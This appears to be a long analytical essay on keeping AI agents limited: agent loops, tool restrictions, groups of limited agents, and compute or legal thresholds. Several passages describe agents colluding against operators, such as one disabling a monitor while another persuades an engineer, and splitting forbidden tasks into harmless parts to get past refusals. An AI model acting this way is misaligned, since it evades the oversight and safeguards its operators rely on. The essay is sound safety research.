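Suppose a language model only outputs the next step toward a goal, given the goal and a record of what has happened so far. It keeps no memory between calls. A short program stores the goal and the record, carries out each step with a few tools, and calls the model again. Someone asks the program to get a refund for a cancelled train.

1. The record is empty. The model's answer is to search the mailbox for the ticket. The program runs the search and adds the booking number and the name of the train company to the record.
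2. The program sends the model the goal and the longer record. The next step is to open the company's refund page. The program does so and records that the form requires proof of the cancellation.
3. The model's answer is now to search the mailbox for a cancellation notice. The program finds one and saves it.
4. The next step is to submit the form with the booking number and the notice. The program submits it and records the confirmation.
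5. The model's answer is that the goal is complete, and the program stops.

The model chose one step at a time, but the system finished a job in which most steps depended on earlier ones. The program contained no information about trains. It supplied the goal and the memory, the tools supplied the actions the system could take, and the model already had the intelligence. Changing the goal in the first line would direct the same program to a different job.

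Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could turn their goalless Scientist AI into an agent, deliberately or by accident. An agent normally needs a lasting record of its goals and situation, so they designed the system to start afresh with every question. But a text file can serve as that record. They add that feeding new observations back into the system could also make it aware of its situation.

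The proposed defence is to have another copy of the system estimate the risk of each question and answer, and withhold any answer that is too risky. But searching a mailbox can be harmless or part of a theft, depending on the plan, so the checking copy would need access to the goal and the record of earlier steps as well as the next step.

#### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, show how much a loop can extend what a model can do. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks this takes at least 2^*D* − 1 moves. Leading language models working alone could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, which takes up to 63 moves, but almost always failed with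 more.

Their system, MAKER, solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. Each call to the model chose one move and passed the new position on to the next call. To catch errors, the system asked for the same move several times, until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. It also discarded answers with warning signs, such as a wrong format. If the model is right with probability *p* and there is only one plausible wrong answer, the right one wins the vote with probability

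*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

If a model is right on 99% of moves, the formula gives it a 34% chance of getting through all 1,048,575 moves with a lead of three votes. With a lead of four, the chance is 98.9%, and each move takes about four calls. The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If the model makes the same mistake every time, voting won't help.

Small models without special training in reasoning were good enough for this. A builder therefore can't rely on a model's errors to keep an agent from completing long tasks, at least when the task divides into small steps that the model usually gets right.

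But the researchers had decided in advance what counted as a step, and dividing a task into steps automatically remains an open problem. MAKER is evidence that a loop lets a weak model carry out a very long procedure, but not that the model could devise one itself, as it would have to do to escape human control.

#### Loops that plan

Running a one-step agent in a loop does not always give it a longer horizon. A heating controller already runs in a loop, and it still looks only a minute ahead. The refund program worked because the model could identify which step would help reach a distant goal.

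A program can also do the planning itself if the model can predict what each action would do. Suppose a delivery robot works on a grid of 100 squares and may or may not be carrying the key to a locked door. There are 200 possible situations and four moves in each. A program can query the model 800 times, once for each move in each situation, then use an ordinary shortest-path method to find the route that fetches the key first. The system can therefore plan the whole trip with a model that predicts only one step ahead. An office or the internet has far too many possible situations for this to work, so a program there would have to rely on the model's judgement to rule out most of them.

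### Calls to a stronger model

Giving a narrow agent access to a general model removes all the limits on its capability. The agent only has to pass on questions and carry out the answers, so the whole system is as capable as the general model, except for whatever is lost in those two steps.

Giving a small model evidence that a larger model has found can make it much more accurate. Liu and colleagues took 926 questions that a model with 32 billion weights had answered correctly and gave the evidence it had found to a model with 1.7 billion. The small model answered 74.7% of them correctly, compared with 47.9% when it searched for itself. The lower figure matches its score on a separate set of questions that hadn't been selected this way, so part of the increase may come from easier questions, but the small model could clearly use the evidence.

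A builder may unintentionally give a limited agent access to a general model through one of its tools. Toolformer's tools included a question-answering system and a translator, and today either could be a general model. A search engine that writes its own answers or another company's customer service chat could be one too. The safest approach is to treat any tool that accepts and returns free text as a general model until tests show otherwise.

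### Restricting the tools

A builder can give the agent a fixed list of tools and make each one as narrow as the job allows. A calculator is safer than a Python interpreter, and a button that orders one of 50 approved chemicals is safer than a web browser. But the agent gets stuck whenever a job needs something that isn't on the list, and a person has to step in.

Search can cover a chosen collection of documents instead of the whole web. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train a model without dangerous knowledge and then let only trusted users connect it to a database containing that knowledge. Restricting search limits a small model more than a large one, because the small model knows so little without it.

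A provider can also cap the length of each answer, the number of calls and the amount of memory. These caps make long jobs slower or impossible. But customers who can call the model from their own software can easily get around them by keeping the goal and the record of the work on another computer and sending what look like unrelated questions. If the weights are public, anyone can attach any tool and avoid all of these restrictions.

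Fixed tool lists, restricted search and caps on calls and memory limit an agent's affordances. They may be very effective, but safety then depends on controlling access rather than on the agent's limited intelligence. A general model trained without virology data stays safe on that subject only while it has no search engine. A network trained from scratch to choose commands for a drug-discovery robot can't read a web page, so connecting it to a browser would not make it more capable. A builder can find out which kind of safety an agent has by asking what would happen if somebody gave it a browser, a memory and a loop. If the result would be dangerous, the agent needs the same access controls as a general model.

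### Testing the whole system

To measure how much of a limit remains when an agent has tools, a builder can test the limited model and an otherwise identical unlimited one, each with and without tools. Suppose that on questions about the missing subject, the limited model scores 30% alone and 70% with tools, while the unlimited model scores 75% and 80%. The limit then lowers the score by 45 points without tools but by only 10 with them. To assess misuse, the builder should also test a person who has the same tools but no model, to see what the agent adds.

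Testing an agent without tools can't replace testing it with the tools its users will have, because the results may understate what it can do. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* reports that a model trained to run code did much worse when it could no longer do so.

Testing an untrained model with tools can also be misleading, since small models often use tools badly without training. They may not need much. *SimpleSearch-VL* (2026) describes training a model with 8 billion weights to search for information about images, using 5,000 worked examples and another 2,000 for reinforcement learning. The model's average score rose by 15.8 points, and it beat a competing search agent with 30 billion weights on all five tests they shared. A tester should therefore train a copy of the agent to use its tools well, and give that copy somewhat better tools than the real agent will have.

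The builder also has to repeat the tests when a tool changes, even if the model hasn't. If a search engine starts adding answers written by a general model, every agent that uses it becomes more capable, and the builder may get no warning.

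## What happens when limited agents are combined

An agent's tools can include other agents, and a group of agents may be able to do things that no member can do alone. Every agent could then stay within its limits while the group did what the builders wanted to prevent.

Researchers disagree about whether to welcome groups of limited agents. Drexler sees many specialised systems as a way to get the benefits of general intelligence without building a general agent. Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind warn that general intelligence might first appear in a network of limited agents, without anyone planning it or noticing right away.

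### Drexler's AI services

The basic unit of Drexler's proposal is the service, a system that produces a limited result for a given task within a limited time and budget. Some services do the work, some coordinate others, and some develop new services. A request that no existing service can handle would go through roughly these steps:

1. A coordinating service divides the request into tasks and looks for a service that fits each one.
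2. If a task has no match, a development service trains a new system for it or combines existing ones.
3. Developers test the new service and release it in a fixed form, so it doesn't keep changing itself while in use.
4. The service joins the collection, which can now handle similar requests.

Drexler gives several reasons why such a collection would be safer than a single general agent. A service with a bounded task gains nothing from seizing resources or preventing its own shutdown. Training for efficiency also penalizes effort spent on anything else. Because services exchange information through defined channels, people can inspect it.

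These services perform narrow tasks but may have broad knowledge. Drexler's example is a translation system with superhuman knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, which it uses only to translate. He accepts that restricting knowledge could make some services safer, but thinks others need broad knowledge. Much of his safety case therefore depends on bounded goals, and a builder can adopt his structure without limiting the intelligence of any service.

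Drexler also warns that connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. He thinks it is particularly hard to deal with people who deliberately build adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible.

### Replies to Drexler

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, but weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

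Ngo doubts that complex tasks divide neatly. While writing his reply, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how separate services would share that work. People also use the same mental abilities for most tasks. If many services need similar abilities, merging them may be more efficient, and that would produce the kind of general system Drexler hoped to avoid.

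Even if the services stay separate, something has to combine them for new tasks. Ngo argues that a service trained to do this would need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to follow long plans. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Ngo guesses that Drexler would reply that bounded services could do the coordinating too. That reply again depends on whether the work can be divided.

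In his summary of Drexler's report, Rohin Shah adds an objection from the history of machine learning. In computer vision and language processing, systems that learned a whole task at once eventually beat systems that engineers assembled from parts. Shah therefore expected services to come first, but a single general agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one. In the comments, Wei Dai asked why nobody would build a general agent out of services as soon as the services were available. Shah thought Drexler would answer that such an agent could do little that the services couldn't already do. That removes one motive for building it, but someone might still want an agent that needs less supervision. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, lists when people would want agents among the questions that Drexler says little about.

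Four years after his report, Drexler reviewed it in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but language models provided translation, coding and medical answers with a single technology. He conceded that this weakened his claim that a general agent would be much more complex to build, and that general agents now seemed likely. In a more recent essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he maintains that AI development is still moving in the direction he expected, because systems with many components have become dominant.

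Shah's expectation about the components has held up better, since the strongest systems in mathematics and coding are general models or began as them. Drexler was right that developers would organise AI into separate roles. But a general model used as a translator keeps its other abilities, so many of today's systems have the structure he described without the narrow components.

### General intelligence from a network

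*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) builds on Drexler's model but concentrates on what could go wrong. In its "patchwork AGI" scenario, agents that are individually far from general intelligence pass tasks to one another until the network can do almost anything a person can.

Their argument is partly economic. A top general model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will buy cheaper specialized agents and software that assigns them work. Shared communication standards, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, make it easier for agents from different companies to find and use one another. As these connections become easier to make, agents will form more of them.

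A network of limited agents could gain general ability gradually as agents join, or suddenly when someone introduces a better coordinator. It might not need a central coordinator, because agents could request or buy help from each other. People could also fill gaps, for example by doing physical work for a network that sets its own objectives.

Drexler agrees with Tomašev and colleagues that a collection of limited systems can be generally intelligent. They differ mainly over whether it would act as a single agent. Tomašev and colleagues compare groups of agents to corporations, which can pursue aims that differ from those of their employees. Drexler points out that systems made of competing parts don't generally behave like a single agent, and that engineers can choose parts that check one another. His argument is convincing for a system that somebody designs and supervises, but much weaker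 for agents from hundreds of companies that find each other in an open market.

General intelligence now seems less likely to appear first in a patchwork of weak agents than it did when Tomašev and colleagues were writing, because general models have advanced so quickly since then. But anyone who relies on capability limits still has to consider the possibility, because a patchwork can be built from agents that would each stay within those limits when tested alone.

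### How a group exceeds its members

Tomašev and colleagues give the example of agents producing a financial report. One agent finds news and company filings, a second extracts the figures, and a third writes and runs a program to analyse trends. A coordinator hands out these tasks and combines the results. The group gains ability in four ways.

**A group of agents has all its members' skills.** Together, the first three agents can search, read accounts and program, though each may be able to do only one of these. A builder should therefore apply the escape-skills test to the whole group, as if it were a single agent.

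Combined agents can divide a forbidden job into permitted parts. For example, one agent might be able to read customer records but not send email, while another can send email but not read the records. If the first can pass text to the second, the pair can email the records to anyone.

**It can check results and try again.** This can turn fairly unreliable agents into a reliable group.

A group of limited agents needs a coordinator, either a person or a system, to choose the tasks, match them to agents and remember the plan. Agents that each plan only one step ahead can then complete a long job, if the coordinator can plan it.

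#### The arithmetic of checking

Suppose three agents each do one stage of a job and each succeeds 90% of the time. If every stage has to be right, they finish the job about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

Now add a check that detects every failure, and allow up to three tries per stage. A stage fails only if all three tries do, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one time in 1,000. The group then finishes the job 0.999³, or 99.7%, of the time. In general, with *n* stages, *k* tries and a success rate of *p* per try, the chance is

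(1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*)^*n*

The improvement requires an average of only 1.11 tries per stage. But the formula applies only if failures are independent and the check is perfect. The table shows what happens when one of these conditions isn't met.

| Arrangement | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| One try per stage | 73% |
| Three tries, perfect check | 99.7% |
| Three tries, but the check misses half the errors | 85% |
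| Three tries and a perfect check, but half of first-try failures would recur every time | 86% |
| Three tries, but no check | 73% |

Without a check, a group of agents has no signal for when to try again. An agent that lacks a piece of knowledge or misreads the instructions often fails repeatedly, and another copy of the same model is likely to fail in the same way. A copy used as the checker may therefore approve the mistake.

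A program that fails to guess a password can often guess again, but some jobs don't allow a second try. For example, an agent that fails to deceive an engineer may put the engineer on guard. A builder can therefore count on unreliability as protection only where failures are hard to detect, likely to recur or harmful to the group.

### Experiments with teams of agents

Small models can sometimes beat large ones by working together. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), Żywot, Chen and colleagues gave one coordinator a few specialised helpers and restricted their communication. They tested these teams on fact-finding, science questions, mathematics problems and multi-step reasoning. Some teams outperformed much larger single models, even when the large models could use tools directly.

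The coordinator's ability affected the results more than the helpers' did. This supports part of Ngo's argument, because the coordinator's job is also the hardest to keep narrow. A builder who wants to limit a whole team should therefore start with the coordinator, perhaps by replacing it with a person or a fixed sequence of steps.

Other results are less favourable to teams. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) notes that teams usually make two or three times as many model calls as a single agent. Its experiment gave both the same total budget of calls and used an automatic search to improve their instructions. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, better instructions raised a single agent's success rate from about 66% to 75%. The team reached 77%, but the two-point difference could easily be due to chance. Only the team completed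 nine of the tasks, and only the single agent completed another seven.

That experiment used the same underlying model in every role, so the team had no skills that the single agent lacked. It is good evidence that dividing one model into roles adds little by itself, but it provides almost no evidence about teams of specialists with different knowledge. *Cognitive Cells* (2026), which reviews earlier work, describes the evidence on larger teams as mixed. One system coordinated more than 1,000 agents and improved before levelling off, while in other studies extra calls eventually made results worse.

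Combining agents can also make failure more likely. If a job fails whenever any of *n* agents makes an unnoticed error, and each errs with probability *p*, the chance of failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) uses this to show that the team is at most *n* times as likely to fail as one agent. In the three-stage job, the chance of failure rises from 10% for one agent to 27% for the team, or 2.7 times. If a coordinator catches a share *d* of the errors, the upper limit falls to *n*(1 − *d*).

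*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) measured something similar in an experiment with 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. By its measure, errors grew 17.2-fold in teams of independent agents and 4.4-fold in teams with a central coordinator. However, this measure didn't significantly predict how well a team performed. Coordination also added turns, and teams with a hybrid structure took 6.2 times as many as a single agent.

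Combining limited agents can make them more capable, but the gain depends on whether they have different skills, whether something can check their work, and how good the coordinator is. A builder can use these conditions to decide which combinations to test first.

### Misusing combinations of safe models

A person can also coordinate the agents, possibly for harmful ends. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) paired a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker model that usually complies but often can't do the task. They divided each task so that the capable model received only harmless requests.

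The table shows some of their results. The score for each model alone is the better of two, one from a single request and one from having the model do all the parts itself.

| Task | Weaker model alone | Stronger model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a deliberate security flaw | Llama 2 70B: 3.3% | Claude 3 Opus: 0% | 42.7% |
| Scripts for hacking | Mixtral 8x7B: 10.8% | Claude 3 Opus: 1.5% | 21.5% |
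| Nude images in unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion: 2% | DALL-E 3: 0% | 30% |

Better models usually made the combinations more successful. In a fourth experiment, a pair of models also did better than either alone at writing posts to turn people against a politician. The benefit was larger when the posts had to persuade two people at once.

GPT-4 judged the code and simulated the readers of the political posts, so the exact success rates are uncertain. Stronger jailbreaks of the capable models might also have worked without a second model. But a jump from 3% to 43% is too large to dismiss as a grading problem, and the method would work even if nobody could jailbreak the capable models.

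The capable models in this study had the necessary skills and declined to use them for harm, so refusal was their only safeguard. With a capability limit, a model that really lacks knowledge of virology can't contribute it to any group, however someone divides the task. But the model can still contribute everything else, and another model can supply the virology, so the limit doesn't make the combination safe.

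Jones and colleagues suggest that models with different tools, information or specialisms could be misused in the same way, though they didn't test this. They recommend that developers keep testing after release, because each new model creates new combinations. Testing them all soon becomes impractical, since 20 agents can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. A tester could more realistically list what each agent can contribute, find the combinations that would supply every part of a dangerous task, and test those.

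### Collusion between agents

Agents might also work together against their operators without a person directing them. Suppose one agent can write software, another can persuade people, and both would score higher if their operators stopped correcting them. Each would have a reason to cooperate with the other, because the first could disable a monitor while the second talked an engineer out of investigating.

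To collude deliberately, an agent would have to understand that people are restricting it, that another agent could help, and that the other agent is likely to keep its side of a bargain. The two would also need a way to communicate without their operators noticing. A chess engine or a network trained only to choose laboratory commands has no knowledge of any of this. A general model fine-tuned for one job has this knowledge because its original training data are full of people who cooperate, bargain and keep secrets. Deliberate collusion is therefore a much greater concern among general models in narrow roles than among agents trained only for a narrow task.

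Agents can also collude without understanding what they are doing. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level just by observing the market. An algorithm only has to learn that when it cuts its price, its rival does too, and both earn less. It doesn't need a concept of a rival or an agreement. This collusion stays within the agents' own domain, so it is evidence that narrow agents can jointly harm customers, but not that they could plan an escape together.

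Jones and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Motwani and others as initial evidence that agents built on language models can also collude. Showing that agents can collude is easier than finding out how often they would in ordinary use.

#### Whether designers can prevent it

Drexler argues that collusion is fragile, and lists conditions that make it easier or harder:

| Easier | Harder |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
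| The plot works even if some don't join | One system that doesn't join ruins the plot |
| Similar histories and objectives | Different histories and opposed objectives |
| Repeated decisions that all can observe | Single decisions that others mostly can't observe |
| All the systems know these circumstances | The systems don't share this knowledge |

He proposes having several different systems suggest answers and several others look for faults. None of the systems would keep any memory of earlier tasks. Suppose each of ten critics has a 30% chance of exposing a plot. If they act independently, the chance that all ten fail to expose it is 0.7¹⁰, about 3%. If they are copies of one model that all react the same way, that chance is still 70%.

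Drexler's argument is theoretical, and he made it for systems that answer questions. Agents that work together on a long project often share a memory and interact repeatedly, which puts them closer to the left-hand column. Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents may be copies of one model, which would make their goals less likely to conflict. In his later review, Drexler replies that memory and communication between models are optional. They are, but removing them makes a team less useful.

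Agents with different training are less likely to share an improper goal, but if they do collude, they have a wider range of skills to use. A builder can reduce this risk by adding diverse critics that can only read and report, because such critics make collusion harder to hide and add few new ways for the agents to act.

### Responsibility for a group

When a group of agents causes harm even though each one stayed within its limits, each developer can truthfully say that its agent passed its tests. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "problem of many hands". They suggest adapting corporate law, which can hold a company liable for what its employees do together.

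The comparison works best when one organisation has assembled the group. A bank that connects a search agent, an accounting agent and a payment agent has chosen the combination and can test it, so it seems reasonable to hold the bank responsible for the result. The agents' developers should still tell the bank what each agent can do and which limits they tested. A company that sells a reading agent can't predict every other agent its customers will connect to it.

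Responsibility is harder to assign when agents find one another in an open market. A company has a legal identity and money to pay damages, but a group of agents that worked together for ten minutes may have neither. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the market link every agent to a verified owner and record its decisions in a log that nobody can alter. Agents would deposit money before taking on high-risk tasks and lose it if they acted maliciously or negligently. Insurance would cover harm where responsibility was unclear.

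Tomašev and colleagues also want markets to prevent dangerous combinations of agents from forming. An agent that runs code, for example, would have to go through a monitored gateway to reach one with access to sensitive data. The market's operator could then enforce a limit on the group itself, and would be an obvious party to hold responsible if the gateway failed. But agents are useful because they affect the world outside the market, and each connection to it is also a possible way around the controls. The researchers acknowledge that many of these measures still need to be developed, and suggest starting with narrow, well-defined markets.

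## Keeping limits in place as AI gets cheaper and better

An agent can pass every test, alone and in a group, and its limit can still fail when the builder replaces its model with a newer one. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of computing, so a rule such as "no more than 3 billion weights" or "no more than 10²⁶ operations in training" allows more capable models every year. Limits on breadth don't loosen this way. A chess engine trained with a more efficient method plays better chess but still can't do anything else.

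### How fast the cost of an ability falls

Better training methods and better data both reduce the computing needed to reach a given ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites published estimates of this reduction that range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its own best guess is about tenfold, with an 80% probability that the rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. At a tenfold rate, a developer could match a given model a year later with a tenth of the computing.

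The range is so wide because developers often keep secret how much computing power they use for training, and because tests become too easy within a few years, so few models can be compared over a long period. The calculations also rest on doubtful assumptions. An earlier paper by the same author assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. A critic argued that without this assumption, the rate might be as little as a ninth of the paper's estimate.

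*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how fast the computing needed for a given level of performance falls, all between threefold and fourfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds a much faster rate. It tracks the least computing any model had used to reach each of several test scores, and finds that this halved every two months. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence.) A commenter on the article's LessWrong version thought 60 times was too high and three times too low. A developer who is catching up can train on the leader's outputs, and estimates based only on a model's initial training leave this out.

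#### A fixed threshold over three years

In March 2025, Aguirre proposed capping the training of any model at 10²⁷ operations, more than any developer had used by then. If the computing needed for an ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, an ability that needed *C* operations at the start needs *C*/*g*^*t* after *t* years. The table shows this for an ability that needed exactly 10²⁷ operations at the start.

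| Yearly improvement | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 10 times | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| 50 times | 2 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²³ | 8 × 10²¹ |

If training became ten times more efficient each year, regulators would have to lower the cap from 10²⁷ to 10²⁵ after two years to keep out the same abilities. If they left it at 10²⁷, a developer who used the full amount could by then build a model that would originally have taken 10²⁹.

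Chips also get cheaper. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, chip performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 each year. If methods also improved tenfold each year, the cost of reaching a given ability would fall by a factor of 14.9 annually, and matching the result of a $100 million training run would cost about $450,000 two years later. With a twofold yearly improvement, it would cost about $11 million.

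Regulators already face this problem. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic called a threshold of 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's frontier AI law. Since June it has recommended 10²⁵ because the higher threshold misses some highly capable models (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*).

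#### Small developers and small models

If the computing power needed for a given ability fell tenfold each year, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's computing power would need two years to match the leader's current ability. If it fell threefold each year, the developer would need a little over four years. Those times would shrink to about 14 and 20 months if the developer's computing power also grew fivefold each year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for frontier training runs. The leader would have more capable systems by then, but any dangerous abilities the developer had matched would still be dangerous.

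Running a model can take even less equipment than these figures suggest. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single high-end gaming chip could run open models as good as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. A builder who chose a 3-billion-weight model because such models planned badly should therefore repeat the planning tests on every new model of that size.

Small models may improve more slowly than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: the transformer, a new network design, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more as training runs get larger. In the study's experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern continues, a cap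 on computing would also slow the efficiency gains that make the cap less effective. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, and the conclusion depends on extending the trend to 10²³. Small models can also improve through better training data, including data generated by larger models.

### Whether loss makes a better limit

OpenAI has proposed measuring what a model learns instead of how much computing went into it. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the loss, or prediction error, of the company's models on unseen code after their initial training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a recent model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further unfamiliar abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they won't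 cross until they can understand and monitor their models better.

METR analysed the figures two days later. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. METR's range for the acceleration is 4 to 10 times. Radar Digital reports that measures of the models' capabilities did not speed up to match.

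Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investments in research and computing, and a smaller part to AI's own contributions. A comment in *gw's Shortform* (2026) similarly argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its initial training for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the rate should slow again when the backlog runs out. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. The figures also combine better methods with more computing, so they don't directly measure a fall in cost. They are still a good reason to review thresholds more than once a year, though they can't reliably predict where the thresholds should be in 2028.

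Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered with his own company's data. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning. The table shows his comparison of four OpenAI models, as given in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The last column is Anthropic's index of scores on many tests, where higher is better.

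| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also expects such a limit to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. He would test finished models, test whether they can evade monitoring, place outside auditors in the companies, and require a delay before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. Pachocki had already listed reinforcement learning as a weakness of the measure and proposed using loss alongside other measures, so their views are closer than the exchange suggests.

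### Competition for customers

Suppose two companies sell equally skilled coding agents at the same price, but one company has removed its agent's abilities unrelated to programming. A customer who occasionally needs a contract summarised or an email translated will buy the other agent. The limited agent is safer, but its safety mostly benefits people other than the buyer and seller, so few customers will pay extra for it. Where customers value breadth, a developer who limits an agent's abilities therefore loses business to competitors who don't.

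Buyers don't always value extra capabilities. A hospital gains nothing from a scheduling system that can write poetry, and might prefer one that is easier to certify. As AI gets cheaper, good narrow systems cost less to train, but general models also become so cheap that buyers have less reason to look for anything else.

Developers have experimented with limits, mostly on single skills. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, a general model whose cybersecurity skills it had tried to reduce during training, and restricted the more skilled Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. By October, agents from Anthropic and OpenAI had hacked external systems. Weakening one model does not limit a company's other models, though the hacks are not evidence that the reduction failed in Opus 4.7.

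Microsoft announced plans for something closer to a narrow system. In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads its AI division, described a "humanist superintelligence" that would work on particular problems within limits, with medicine as an early goal. A year later, he spoke of building safe AGI and reported that Microsoft's new base model, MAI-2, had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's code, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. A model that predicts a software company's code this well is not confined to medicine. Microsoft may still build a medical system on top of it, but that system would be a general model specialised for medicine.

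### Acemoglu's case for domain-specific AI

The economist Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel prize in 2024, thinks developers have a reason to specialise their models even if superintelligence is not a threat. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, October 2026), he attributes recent incidents to how models are trained rather than to models being too advanced. He sees no compelling evidence that well-trained and well-monitored models will escape control. In his account, developers use reinforcement learning to push one model towards high scores in coding, then legal work, then mathematics, and adjust the same weights each time. Each round may distort what the model does elsewhere, and he compares the result to a car with a powerful engine and faulty steering.

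His remedy is to use simpler measures of success and to build each application for one domain, with measures suited to that domain. If a model is optimised for legal work and does nothing else, its pursuit of a high score there shouldn't cause wider problems.

Experiments on emergent misalignment support part of this, since training on insecure code or bad car advice changed models' behaviour on unrelated subjects. Acemoglu admits that nobody can know whether ordinary training has the same effect. One of Kaplan's figures is some evidence against the idea that demanding more of a model makes it more brittle. On an automated test for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, Anthropic's small Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and its much more capable Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. But Kaplan warns that newer models are more aware of being tested, which makes the scores hard to interpret.

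The remedy also depends on what "domain-specific" means. Acemoglu would prefer models built for a single purpose, but considers it more realistic to build applications that use only some of a general model's abilities. The model behind such an application keeps its other abilities, so a failure in legal work could still spread. A single-purpose model would confine the damage to its own domain, although it could still game its score there, as the boat-racing agent did. Acemoglu proposes no legal test to tell the two apart and no penalty for ignoring his advice.

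### Legal definitions of narrow AI

A company is unlikely to keep a limit that reduces its sales unless its competitors have to follow it. Lawmakers can limit the amount of computing, which is easy to measure, but a fixed limit allows more capable systems every year. They can also limit the range of things a system can do, which is more durable but much harder to check. Most proposals combine the two.

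#### Aguirre's tiers and safe harbours

Aguirre would regulate systems according to how many of three properties they have: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers could train a system that is strong in one property without permission. If a system is strong in two, they would have to register it before training, then pass independent audits and get approval for a safety case, a documented argument that the risk of major harm is low enough. If it is strong in all three, a government would have to approve their safety plan before training began. He would also ban any model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations, or running at more than 10²⁰ operations per second, until countries agreed to lift the cap.

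Aguirre would also make developers of systems with all three properties liable for any harm the systems cause, even if the developers had not been negligent. A developer could avoid this liability by showing an accredited auditor that its system is narrow. Aguirre defines a narrow system as one with a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks that it is "specifically designed and trained for". The rule is meant to change the competition between the two coding agents, because the company with the broader one would have to insure it against almost everything.

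A developer could exploit that definition by fine-tuning a general model on contracts and calling it a contract system. Aguirre's definition of a passive system covers what the system could do after modest modification, but his definition of a narrow system doesn't. His tiers use a stricter test, under which a system is strongly general if it does many things nobody trained it for and can readily learn new tasks. An auditor applying that test would have to fine-tune the system on unrelated jobs, and the contract model would not qualify as narrow.

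To close another gap, the computing rules count the computing used to train a larger model toward any model distilled from it or trained on its synthetic data. When several networks contribute to an answer, all their computing counts. But computing done before a person significantly changes the material doesn't count, so a developer might pay people to edit the larger model's outputs and thereby exclude its training from the total.

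Aguirre would enforce the caps through the few companies that make advanced chips. The chips could report their location, block connections to unapproved chips and stop working without regular permission. These features don't distinguish a chemistry model from a general one. Attested training would be more useful for that, because the hardware produces a cryptographic proof of the code, data and computing that went into a model. An auditor could then confirm that a supposedly narrow model was trained only on chemistry data.

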